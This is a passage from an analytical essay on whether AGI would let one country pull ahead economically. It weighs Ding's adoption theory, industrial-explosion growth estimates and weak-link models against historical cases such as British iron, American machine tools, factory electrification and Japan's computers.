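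Graylin and Ding agree that adoption matters most, but they disagree about which country is better at it. Graylin thinks China is competing in the right races, and The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a similar opinion article, says China is probably outpacing the United States. Both cite the number of people using Chinese chatbots and the downloads of Chinese models. Ding told Wang in 2025 that the United States was better placed, because more of its institutions train ordinary AI engineers and its universities have closer links with industry. He added that many Chinese companies still didn't use cloud computing, which helps firms put AI models to work. He also doubts that Communist Party direction, which worked for high-speed rail, can spread a technology through thousands of small businesses. Ding uses "adoption" to mean firms reorganising around AI, which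 the number of chatbot users doesn't measure.

### What if AGI supplies the engineers?

Every earlier general-purpose technology, such as the electric motor, depended on people learning how to apply it, which is why Ding puts so much weight on colleges and technical associations. AGI could do much of the training and application itself. By definition, it could read a factory's manuals, write the software that connects its machines, draft the safety case and teach the staff. Its owner could run as many copies as the available chips allowed.

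A growth model from RAND distinguishes between a "Tool World", where specialised AI makes human workers more productive, and an "Agent World", where AI systems can act for themselves and replicate. Ding's mechanism fits the Tool World, because every tool needs a competent user. In the Agent World, AI systems can fill that role themselves. RAND's simulations for 2025 to 2045 suggest that embracing agents could raise economic growth by 3.8 percentage points.

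The firm in the J-curve example would benefit too. If AI did the work of eight of the ten reorganisers and the job took one year instead of three, the firm would give up two units of output instead of 30.

This is a serious problem for Ding's explanation of why some countries adopt faster, but less of a problem for the wider claim that adoption decides who gains. If AGI is a commodity, every country can rent AI engineers, and a good college system gives little advantage. Factories, energy and well-run organisations would then matter more. If the leader keeps AGI to itself, only the leader has this extra labour, and the follower can compensate only with the engineers it already has.

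The reply also assumes that a shortage of skilled people caused most of the delay, but some of it had other causes. An AI engineer can write a safety case overnight, but if the regulator wants a year of operating data, collecting it will still take a year. Managers may refuse to give the AI engineer access to their records, or protect departments that it would make redundant. Much of a firm's knowledge has never been written down, and the employees who have it may not want to help train a replacement. Competition could force slow firms to change or close. New firms could use AGI from the first day, but they would still need premises, equipment and customers.

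Physical work would still need robots or people. Nobody has measured how much of the delay would remain once expertise was abundant, and the forecasts differ widely. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they expect advanced economies to grow by only about 4 to 5% a year over the next 10 to 15 years. At that rate, an economy doubles in 14 to 18 years. Binder, who expects AGI to multiply robots as well, calculates that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year.

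## The case that AGI would build its own industrial base

Binder forecasts much faster growth than Moll and Imas partly because he assumes machines will take over physical work too. He accepts that a country needs factories, energy and skilled labour to turn AGI into power, but he expects AGI to supply them within years.

A country can build more machines, but it can't manufacture people to run them. Robots that could run the machines and build more robots would remove this limit. Physical production might then grow faster and faster, which is called an *industrial explosion*.

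All of this requires AGI that can operate robots, and the definition used so far leaves open whether it can. Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also guide a mechanical arm, because it would already need real-time control and spatial reasoning for remote work. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so the hardware has been good enough for decades. But they used such arms only where a person couldn't go, which suggests that the arms were slower or more expensive than hands.

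### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI.)

In the first stage, AI does the thinking and people do the physical work. Workers might wear a phone camera, for example, so that an AI could watch them and tell them how to do the job better. Davidson and Hadshar think this could multiply physical output by about ten. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, so they allow a factor of 2 for bringing everybody up to that level. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, which gives a factor of 3 for better organisation. Another factor of 2 comes from office workers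 who move into manual jobs once AI has taken over theirs. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round down to ten. In *The industrial explosion*, a forum version of the essay, they expect the increase to take a few years.

Ten looks too high. The factors overlap, since the best firms do well partly because they have better workers. Doubling the workforce also won't double output without more machines, although adding a night shift would help. Binder is more cautious about the gains from better organisation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the series of analyses behind his article. He cites American data in which a factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average factory, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps.

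In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Factories would together make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and the robots that run the machines, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double.

In 2022 American manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. Investing all of it in more buildings and equipment would have doubled them in about two years. This estimate ignores wages, but Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would make up for that. They expect better management by AI to cut the doubling time to a year or less.

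The other estimate starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000, so it would pay back a construction cost of $100,000 in five months. But a robot population that doubled every five months would need new factories within weeks, and building them that fast would cost far more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then cut it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the human thinking that goes into making robots.

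They settle on roughly a year, though at one point they write "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

Growth could then speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar have no trustworthy data on how robot costs fall with experience, so they borrow figures from other industries and guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that would take three months each. The stock of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years, compared with nine years at a steady growth rate. Economists call this *superexponential growth* because the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

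The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things almost atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar reason from biology that smaller replicators copy themselves faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take a doubling time of days or weeks as the upper limit on speed. Flies do reproduce this quickly, but nobody knows how to build a machine that copies itself as fast and also makes industrial materials such as steel.

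### Binder's input-output calculation

Binder gets a similar doubling time from much more detailed data. He uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He keeps the production methods of 2017, replaces every worker with robots and chips, and calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it produced.

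The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find this rate. If *x* is the list of all the industries' yearly outputs and *g* is the growth rate, then

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here A·x is what the industries use up in production, such as steel and electricity, and D·x replaces worn-out equipment. B·x is the equipment the industries need to operate, so g·B·x is the new equipment they need each year to grow at the rate *g*. Solving the equation gives the growth rate and the mix of industries that makes it possible.

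Suppose there is only one industry, in which machines worth 100 produce new machines at a rate of 90 a year, after the cost of materials. Of those 90, 10 replace worn-out machines and 80 add to the stock, so *g* is 0.8 a year. With continuous reinvestment, the stock doubles in about ten months.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder shows how the answer changes as he adds complications. The doubling times below follow from his growth rates, and each row includes the complications in the rows above it.

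| Complication added | Doubling time with factories run as today (years) | Doubling time with factories run day and night (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and chips cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy cost more | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume roughly half of output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The doubling time of about a year assumes that the economy reinvests everything. With construction delays and ordinary consumption, doubling takes two to three years, which is still far faster than the 28 years it takes an economy growing at 2.5% a year.

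In the article, Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate. But in his tables, such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, with factories running day and night and before accounting for the later complications.

He also thinks the calculation is conservative, because factories designed for expensive human workers would suit robots badly. A steel mill of 1947 employed more people per ton of steel than a modern one but needed less machinery, so the older design would be cheaper if robot labour were almost free. He estimates that such changes could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, but he calls them a grab bag, each with its own uncertainties.

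Input-output tables measure averages in dollars, a weakness that including more industries would only partly fix. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that production of the most advanced chips might be too complex to double every year. Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of the necessary capital to hold growth back, but he conceded that he hadn't investigated in detail and that the tables might hide such a shortage inside a larger sector. The readers have a point, because a part can be a tiny share of total cost and still stop production if only one supplier knows how to make it.

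### The slower path from today's economy

No existing economy has the mix of industries that grows fastest. Machinery is about 1% of American output today and would be 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he calculates how quickly the United States could switch to this mix if a planner made the best possible choices and nobody's consumption fell.

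Production of machinery and metals doubles within months, because so little of today's economy makes them. Energy takes longest, since it is already a large industry and power stations are expensive. With factories running day and night, a construction delay of half a year and half of GDP invested, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. With a delay of a year and 30% of GDP invested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Robots go from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

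The model assumes that the technology for full automation is ready on the first day and that investors respond at once, which makes these times too short. But the economy would probably have shifted somewhat towards automation before AGI arrived, which would shorten them.

An industrial base built by AGI could start small and still grow quickly. In a simpler version of the model, investors divert part of GDP into a separate sector that is run entirely by robots and reinvests everything it produces. If they divert 13% of GDP, total output doubles in about five years. It still doubles in about twelve years if they divert only 0.1%, because the robot sector's growth compounds.

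This supports the third position if the rival has no AGI. If the follower gets AGI soon afterwards, the amount of industry each side starts with matters much more. Binder writes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A follower that began with four times as much industry would cancel that lead. Even against an equally large follower, the fourfold lead would take time to develop. On Binder's slower path, the leader has not yet doubled its energy production after two years, and it would reach a fourfold lead only years later, when both economies were doubling every year. Until then, the leader would have many more machine tools than the follower, but not overwhelmingly more of everything.

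### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AGI might make economic growth superexponential, because output could buy more robots and research, which would produce more output. Two economies that grow at the same steady percentage keep the same relative size, but under superexponential growth the larger one would grow faster and increase its lead, even if both had the same technology.

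He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is the size of an economy at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose *k* is 0.05, and two countries start with outputs of 1 and 0.8. They grow at first by 5% and 4% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
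|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| 19 | 20 | 3.33 | 6 |

For ten years the larger country's lead hardly grows. Its output in the equation becomes infinite in year 20, which is impossible, so some physical limit has to slow growth before then. The size of the gap depends on where that limit lies.

One fully automated economy can outgrow another only if growth keeps accelerating. In Binder's calculation, technology stands still and robots multiply at a fast but constant rate, so the relative size of two such economies never changes. Momoda, Ogawa and Shimizu (2024), in *Automation and Growth Patterns in an Open Economy*, reach a related result in a model of two trading countries. If one country achieves perpetual growth by automating every task, the other cannot.

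Davidson raises four objections to his own argument, one of which is that countries that trade with each other grow as a single bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world would outgrow it if they traded freely and had the same AI. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks that a lead in AI could raise the American share that far, as industrialisation once raised Britain's, and that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

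No country makes everything it needs, so one that suddenly stopped trading would have to reinvent, for instance, the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines output falling to a third everywhere, which would still leave the leader with more than half of the total. He thinks a country might accept such a loss if its economy were doubling every year, or might cut its trade ties gradually to avoid most of it.

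Davidson worries more about copying, because the leader has to discover new technologies while followers can buy a robot and take it apart. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks this would take a huge, well-coordinated effort, but he can imagine it from a small group that had seized power, or from an American-led bloc that extended today's export controls on chips to keep AGI from authoritarian countries.

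The remaining objection is that forming a bloc would set a precedent for splitting it. If 51 people out of 100 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Everyone might foresee this and refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this would stop a bloc that shared an ideology, or a single country, whose government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

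Davidson also raises a stronger objection to the idea of a decisive lead than the one about precedent. AGI needs physical things to work with, and most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. An American AI would earn the most by telling German workers how to build robots with German machines, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if the country has a big lead in AI. American companies might still take most of the profits or gradually buy the factories. However, a government can seize a factory on its own soil but not a share of the profits held abroad.

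Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard to stop its technology from spreading, and he is unsure whether it would succeed. He thinks a single company is less likely to manage it. Growth would have to stop eventually, and rivals could then catch up. The leader might prevent this by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He leaves aside the possibility that rivals would go to war to stop the leader.

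### Weak links

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement over explosive growth to Jones's weak links, the slow tasks that hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify these weak links by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which makes a plentiful task a very poor replacement for a scarce one.

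Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changed. With an elasticity of σ, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely good software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work is about a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, GDP would instead rise by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple.

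These figures are a good argument against the claim that AGI without robots would make its owner overwhelmingly rich, but they don't weaken Binder's case, because in his scenario robots also do the other two-thirds of the work.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy that automates more and more of its tasks, including those in research. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 13% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor instead forecasts growth of at least 30%, and expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

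So the two sides agree about what full automation would do. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes another economic model in which output becomes infinite in finite time if the economy can keep adding capital. Binder argues that a forecast of slow growth is really a forecast that full automation won't happen, and therefore a claim about technology. That seems right, so an economic model can't settle the question unless its builders know how fast automation will go. Jones and Tonetti infer the pace from history by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks industries had automated and when, a method they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

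Perhaps a few tasks will never be automated. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which 5% of tasks always need people. Growth then eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

Binder replies that production can grow a great deal before a shortage of workers holds it back. If 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks and machines take over 19 of them, the other 95 workers can move to the last task. That task then has 20 times as many workers, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. At one doubling a year, this takes a little over four years, and Binder expects somebody to have automated the last task by then.

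The reply works only if the other workers can do the last task. If that task is maintaining the machines that print chips, 95 former lorry drivers would need some years of training before they could help much. And if people still have to do one task in five, production can grow only fivefold, a limit it would reach in little more than two years.

Still, twenty times the production of steel, drones and electricity would probably be enough to defeat a rival, even without endless growth. Many of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on doing for decades have little to do with such production. Their examples include comforting a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only the rewiring is likely to delay a weapons factory. If childcare stays expensive, it will hold down GDP, which counts everything people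 pay for, but it won't stop a government from building tanks.

Jones and Tonetti mention that another economist, Benjamin Jones, suggests bottlenecks could limit growth even if AI automated research and development. Testing a new design would still take time, and not everything people want increases with the number of machines. Doubling the number of self-driving cars would not halve the time it takes to cross a city, and might cause a traffic jam. But demand for ordinary goods would last through several doublings of output, since Binder estimates that the world would need to produce more than ten times its present physical output for everyone to live like a wealthy American.

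In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine nine arguments against the idea that AI automation would cause explosive growth, which they define as 30% a year or more. These include regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They find most of the arguments unlikely to be decisive, often because nobody has worked out how much growth each bottleneck would still allow. Even so, they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even, because the prediction applies economic models far outside the conditions in which they have worked.

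One of their calculations shows how much growth could depend on the cost of robots. In a simple model without technological progress, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves. From 2023 chip prices, they estimate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, so a saving rate of 20% would be enough. That estimate doesn't include a robot body. They mention industrial robots that cost about $100,000 each, and if every AI worker needed one, the same formula would require a saving rate of 83%. If each robot worked day and night in place of four people, the rate would be about 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached.

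Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously than most of the other counterarguments. It could prevent explosive growth, but generally only with lasting global cooperation. Binder doubts that such cooperation would hold, because any country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years. But if voters in the country that built AGI kept robots out of its factories for five years, a less scrupulous rival with slightly older AI could build the larger industrial base. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance this way.

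## What earlier industrial revolutions show

Forecasts of an industrial explosion rely on calculations, because nobody has ever seen one. Ding uses history to argue that adoption matters more than invention, comparing three industrial revolutions and asking why one country pulled ahead in each.

### Two explanations for the rise of great powers

Most political scientists have favoured the leading-sector theory, which Ding opposes. It holds that great powers rise through new industries, such as cotton textiles around 1800 or chemicals around 1900. The country that invents the new products can, on this view, charge monopoly prices for a while, and its firms use the profits to fund the next inventions. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, sums up the theory as hegemony through a near-monopoly on innovation in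 these industries.

This explanation is hard to separate from Ding's, because the countries that invent technologies are often quick to use them too. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), Ding looks for points on which the two differ. If monopoly profits drive a country's rise, its economy should surge soon after the breakthrough, and the growth should come mainly from the new industry. If widespread use matters more, the surge should come decades later and in many industries at once. The countries that fall behind should then be poor at adopting technologies, even if they were good at inventing them.

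Angus Maddison's rough but widely used estimates of historical incomes show the broad course of the first two revolutions. The table sets British GDP per person at 100 in every year.

| Year | Britain | Netherlands | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 100 | 170 | 42 | 73 |
| 1820 | 100 | 108 | 74 | 63 |
| 1870 | 100 | 86 | 77 | 58 |
| 1913 | 100 | 82 | 108 | 74 |

### Britain and cheap iron

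The first industrial revolution ran from about 1760 to 1840. Ding told The Wire China that its key general-purpose technology was cheap iron, which made early machinery possible. In 1784 the ironmaster Henry Cort patented puddling, which used coal instead of scarce charcoal to turn brittle pig iron into workable wrought iron. British furnaces made about 70,000 tons of pig iron in 1788 and nearly ten times as much in 1830.

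Cort and James Watt, who improved the steam engine, were British, but French inventors came up with the Jacquard loom, chlorine bleaching and a process for making soda from salt. France also had better schools for its most gifted engineers. In Ding's view, Britain's advantage was its large number of competent mechanics, who could install a machine in an ordinary workshop and keep it running. These mechanics met scientists and entrepreneurs through associations and attended evening lectures at mechanics' institutes.

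The timing fits his theory. In 1820, sixty years after the revolution began, Britain was still slightly poorer per person than the Netherlands, and it moved clearly ahead only in the following decades. Supporters of the leading-sector view can answer that cotton goods made up about half of British exports by 1830, so one inventive industry did earn a great deal of money.

Iron is a slightly awkward example for Ding because he considers it both as a possible leading sector and as a possible general-purpose technology. Which theory the British iron industry supports therefore depends on whether the ironmasters' profits or their customers' machines contributed more to growth. The mechanics' institutes are a weaker part of the account, because most of them opened after 1820 and so can't explain how Britain found its mechanics in the 1780s. Apprenticeships and informal networks of craftsmen must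 have supplied most of them.

### The United States and Germany

Germany had the world's best chemists before 1914. Its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and in 1913 BASF began to produce fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. But Germany did not replace Britain as the leading power, which suggests that leading sectors do not decide which countries rise.

The United States did instead, with the duller technology of machine tools, which cut and shape metal and are used to make other machines. Good machine tools can produce parts uniform enough to fit any copy of a product without being filed by hand. British engineers had invented many of the tools, and a French gunsmith had made muskets with interchangeable parts in the 1780s. American gunmakers adopted the method, followed in turn by makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars.

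Ding again attributes this to training. After 1862, the American government gave land to the states to fund colleges that taught engineering and agriculture, and the country trained many mechanical engineers of average ability. The United States also did well in chemistry without leading the science, because its firms used basic chemical processes in many industries.

This is the strongest of the three cases for Ding's argument, since the country that led the most celebrated new science did not become the leading economy. The growth figures support the argument less clearly. Between 1870 and 1913, GDP per person grew by about 1.8% a year in the United States, 1.6% in Germany and 1.0% in Britain. Germany therefore grew nearly as fast as the United States, and most of the gap in GDP per person between them in 1913 had already existed in 1870. The United States also had cheap land, oil, a huge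 domestic market and a population that rose from 40 million to 97 million. Some of those advantages would have made it a great power even if its engineering schools had been like Germany's.

Ding uses the American case and that of the Soviet Union after the Second World War to argue that a country's capacity to spread innovations predicts its long-term growth better than its capacity to produce them. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 but never came close to American living standards.

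### Why factories were slow to electrify

Electricity is the best-known example of a long delay between an invention and its economic effects. The generator dates from 1871 (IMF review of Ding's book, 2024), but most American factories did not use electric power for decades afterwards. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), written when people were asking why computers had done so little for productivity.

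The first central power stations opened at the start of the 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. The motors' share passed half around 1920, four decades after the first stations opened.

A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned iron shafts under the ceilings, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Engineers built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and placed each machine according to how much power it needed, even if this meant carrying half-finished goods back and forth. The shafts turned all day, whether or not anybody was using the machines, and a broken belt could stop a whole room.

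Many factory owners began by replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts. This saved some fuel but little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. A factory could then have one storey, a light roof and plenty of windows, with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Workers could repair or move one machine while the others kept running. But this required a new building, and engineers and architects who knew how to design it.

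An owner with a working factory often had good reason to delay switching to electric power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old factory costs $80 per unit of output to run. A new electric one would cost $65 to run plus $25 for the building and equipment, a total of $90, so the owner keeps the old factory. Someone who has no factory yet has to pay the $25 with either design. The old design would therefore cost them $105, so they choose the electric one at $90. In such a case, the better technology spreads only as fast as industry expands and old buildings wear out.

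David found that factory electrification sped up after about 1914 to 1917, when power from utilities became much cheaper relative to other prices. In the 1920s, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade. The spread of electric motors statistically accounts for roughly half of that acceleration.

Ding writes mostly about skills, but the factory owners in David's account also waited because they had already paid for their old buildings. AGI could supply the architect and the engineer at once, but replacing a sound factory would still not be worthwhile unless the new one was so much cheaper to run that the savings covered the cost of building it. Cheap robots might make that possible in some industries. A country that is building many new factories anyway can adopt new technology sooner, even if its engineers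 are no better.

### Japan and the spread of computers

In 1988 Japanese companies made about half of the world's chip sales, well ahead of American companies. According to Ding's thesis, Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's from 1960 to 1990. Many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power, and the leading-sector account justified that expectation.

In the 1990s, the American lead in the use of computers widened, and Japan stopped catching up with the United States in GDP per person. Computers made less difference to services in Japan than in the United States. Ding connects this to education, because American universities had built up computer science degrees and could supply programmers to firms outside the electronics industry.

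Ding uses Japan as a case where the rival theory's prediction failed. But the United States did more than adopt computers. Its companies invented the microprocessor and controlled the most profitable part of the business, since most personal computers ran on Microsoft's Windows and Intel's chips. Ding's thesis discusses this as "Wintelism". A believer in leading sectors could argue that the leading sector had moved from memory chips to software and processors, where the United States led.

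The political scientist David Kang raises another objection in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews in the journal *Asia Policy* with a reply by Ding. Kang thinks Japan had too few people. He also blames a complacent political culture that put off reforms. He calculates that Japan's economy grew by less than 1% a year between 1990 and 2019. At 3%, it would have ended up almost as large as China's.

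Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since in the early 1990s its GDP per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total GDP 71%. These figures are inconsistent, because Ding also says that Japan had about half as many people as the United States, which would put its total GDP at about 43% of America's. The 71% probably comes from converting yen into dollars at market rates when the yen was very strong. Kang exaggerates too, giving the United States of the 1990s 350 million people, which is tens of millions too many. Still, if Japan's economy was closer to two-fifths of America's than to three-quarters, better use of computers would not have been enough for Japan to overtake the United States.

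The same problem affects Ding's comparison with China. He puts China's GDP at about 65% of America's, below the share Japan reached at its peak, and concludes that China has further to go. Adjusted for China's lower prices, its economy has been larger than America's for about a decade. Ding cares more about income per person and total factor productivity, which are still much lower in China. But a contest between states depends partly on how many tanks and ships each can build, as well as how efficiently it builds them.

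Kang's argument also assumes that a country with more people has more workers, which would no longer hold if robots did the work.

### The statistical test and the critics

Three revolutions are a small sample, and Ding knew how each had ended before he chose his explanation. His book therefore includes a statistical chapter on developed and emerging economies between 1995 and 2020, in which he finds that countries with broader training in software engineering also made more use of computers.

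The result supports one step in his argument, that skills lead to adoption. It doesn't show whether adoption then makes a country more powerful, and most of the countries in the sample had no prospect of becoming great powers. Adoption could also be partly the cause of the skills. A country where every office has computers needs programmers, so its universities have a reason to train them.

The reviewers in Drezner and colleagues mostly accept that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors. Drezner's main complaint is that the theory works only in hindsight. In 1880, for example, nobody could be sure that electricity was a general-purpose technology. Ding answers that researchers have begun to measure early on whether a technology is general-purpose, for example by counting how many classes of patents use words associated with it. But patents record what inventors hope to do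 with a technology, and many never lead to a product.

Drezner also thinks the theory is hard to use, because if the decisive changes begin decades before one country overtakes another, no government will have the patience to act on them. Ding replies that his job was to find the answer, and that acting on it is up to policymakers. He does advise them, for example, not to turn away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

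Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask which features of an education system make technology spread, since calling a system good because adoption followed is circular. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify them. Education has served the same purpose each time but in different forms, from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees. He suggests, as something to investigate, that decentralised systems may respond better to new demands for skills.

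They also object that Ding treats each country too much in isolation. Governments sometimes block a technology at home, as they accuse the Trump administration of doing with renewable energy, and some countries depend on foreign suppliers who could cut them off. The second point is especially important for AGI. No country in Ding's three cases managed to keep the general-purpose technology to itself. Americans could buy or copy British machine tools, and Japanese firms could buy American computers. None of the cases therefore includes a rival that had good engineers but no access to the technology.

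### Is AI spreading faster?

If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, the first country to build AGI will gain little from it for years. In the past, technologies took a long time just to reach most countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Generative AI was in use in nearly every economy within 16 months of ChatGPT's release, although low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of the traffic.

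Some of the best figures on how fast AI is spreading come from programming. *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*, from the Austrian university IT:U, describes a study of more than 30 million contributions to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written code and found that AI's share of new code by American programmers rose from about 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% at the end of 2024. Electric motors took about ten years to go from 5% of American factory power to a quarter, so by this comparison AI spread roughly five times as fast.

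The comparison favours AI, because a programmer can start using it in an afternoon for the price of a subscription, whereas a factory owner had to buy motors and rewire the building. Python code on GitHub is also a small and unusually favourable part of the economy. Even so, the researchers estimated that AI had raised programmers' output of code by only 3.6%, and experienced programmers got nearly all of the benefit. That resembles the early electric factories, in which a new motor turned the old shafts. The data stop in 2024, before agents could carry out long programming tasks by themselves, so the gains may have become much larger since.

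For the wider economy, international organisations still list obstacles like those David described. According to a World Bank report, the long-term gains from AI depend on skills, reorganised firms and complementary inventions, among other things. *Connect, adopt, absorb*, a chapter by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists poor infrastructure and prices that many people can't afford as further obstacles. Neither organisation is discussing AGI, however. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI could be a special case because it replaces workers and might drive its own spread by replicating itself. Even so, extra AI programmers would do little for places without reliable electricity.

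Adoption will probably be very uneven. It may take only two or three years for work like programming. Where adoption needs new buildings, the 1920s are still a reasonable guide unless robots can do the construction much faster. A leader could then be far ahead of its rival in research and hacking but have much the same steelworks.

### Could adoption itself lead to dominance?

Ding's evidence doesn't rule out one country ending up far ahead of all the others. Britain adopted new technology better than its rivals and became the world's strongest power. In his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson uses a figure of about eightfold for the rise in Britain's share of world output. He projects that a similar rise would give the United States about 70% of world output.

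A projection of about 70% of world output for the United States makes sense only if the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's rises eightfold. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output, so this ratio is about 1 to 3. It would become 8 to 3, giving the United States 8 parts out of 11, or 73%. Multiplying the American share itself by eight would give an impossible 200%. For a small economy like early Britain's, the share and the ratio are nearly equal, so multiplying either one gives a similar result.

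The choice of period matters too. Maddison's estimates put Britain's share of world output at about 1.1% in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.0% in 1870. The table shows what would happen if the United States started with a 25% share and grew as much relative to the rest of the world as Britain did.

| Period of British growth | Growth relative to the rest of the world | Resulting American share |
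|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1870 | 8.9-fold | 75% |
| 1700 to 1870 | 3.3-fold | 52% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 1.8-fold | 38% |

The eightfold rise took more than three and a half centuries, and the first two had nothing to do with steam or factories. The estimate for 1500 is also little more than an educated guess. If only growth since 1700 counts, a rise like Britain's would give the United States barely more than half of world output, the share Davidson thinks a country needs to outgrow everyone else. The British precedent doesn't show that AGI would take the United States well past that share. AGI might change relative growth by more than steam did, but the argument would then depend on models of AGI rather than on the British precedent.

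Britain also achieved what dominance it had with a surprisingly small share of world output, which peaked at around 9%. Total output was a poor guide to power when only one side had industrialised. In 1820 China's economy was about six times as large as Britain's, yet Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842 with a small force that included an iron steamship.

Britain could not treat France or the United States in the same way, because they were industrialising too. They bought British machines, hired British mechanics and built their own railways. By 1913 the American economy was more than twice the size of Britain's, and the German economy was slightly larger than Britain's.

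## How far research can advance without more laboratories and experiments

Unlike steam power, AGI could produce knowledge as well as goods, and some knowledge needs no equipment beyond the computers AGI already runs on. A leader in AGI with few laboratories could get far ahead in fields where computers are enough. In fields that need experiments, its AI would produce ideas much faster than anyone could test them.

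### Marginal returns to intelligence

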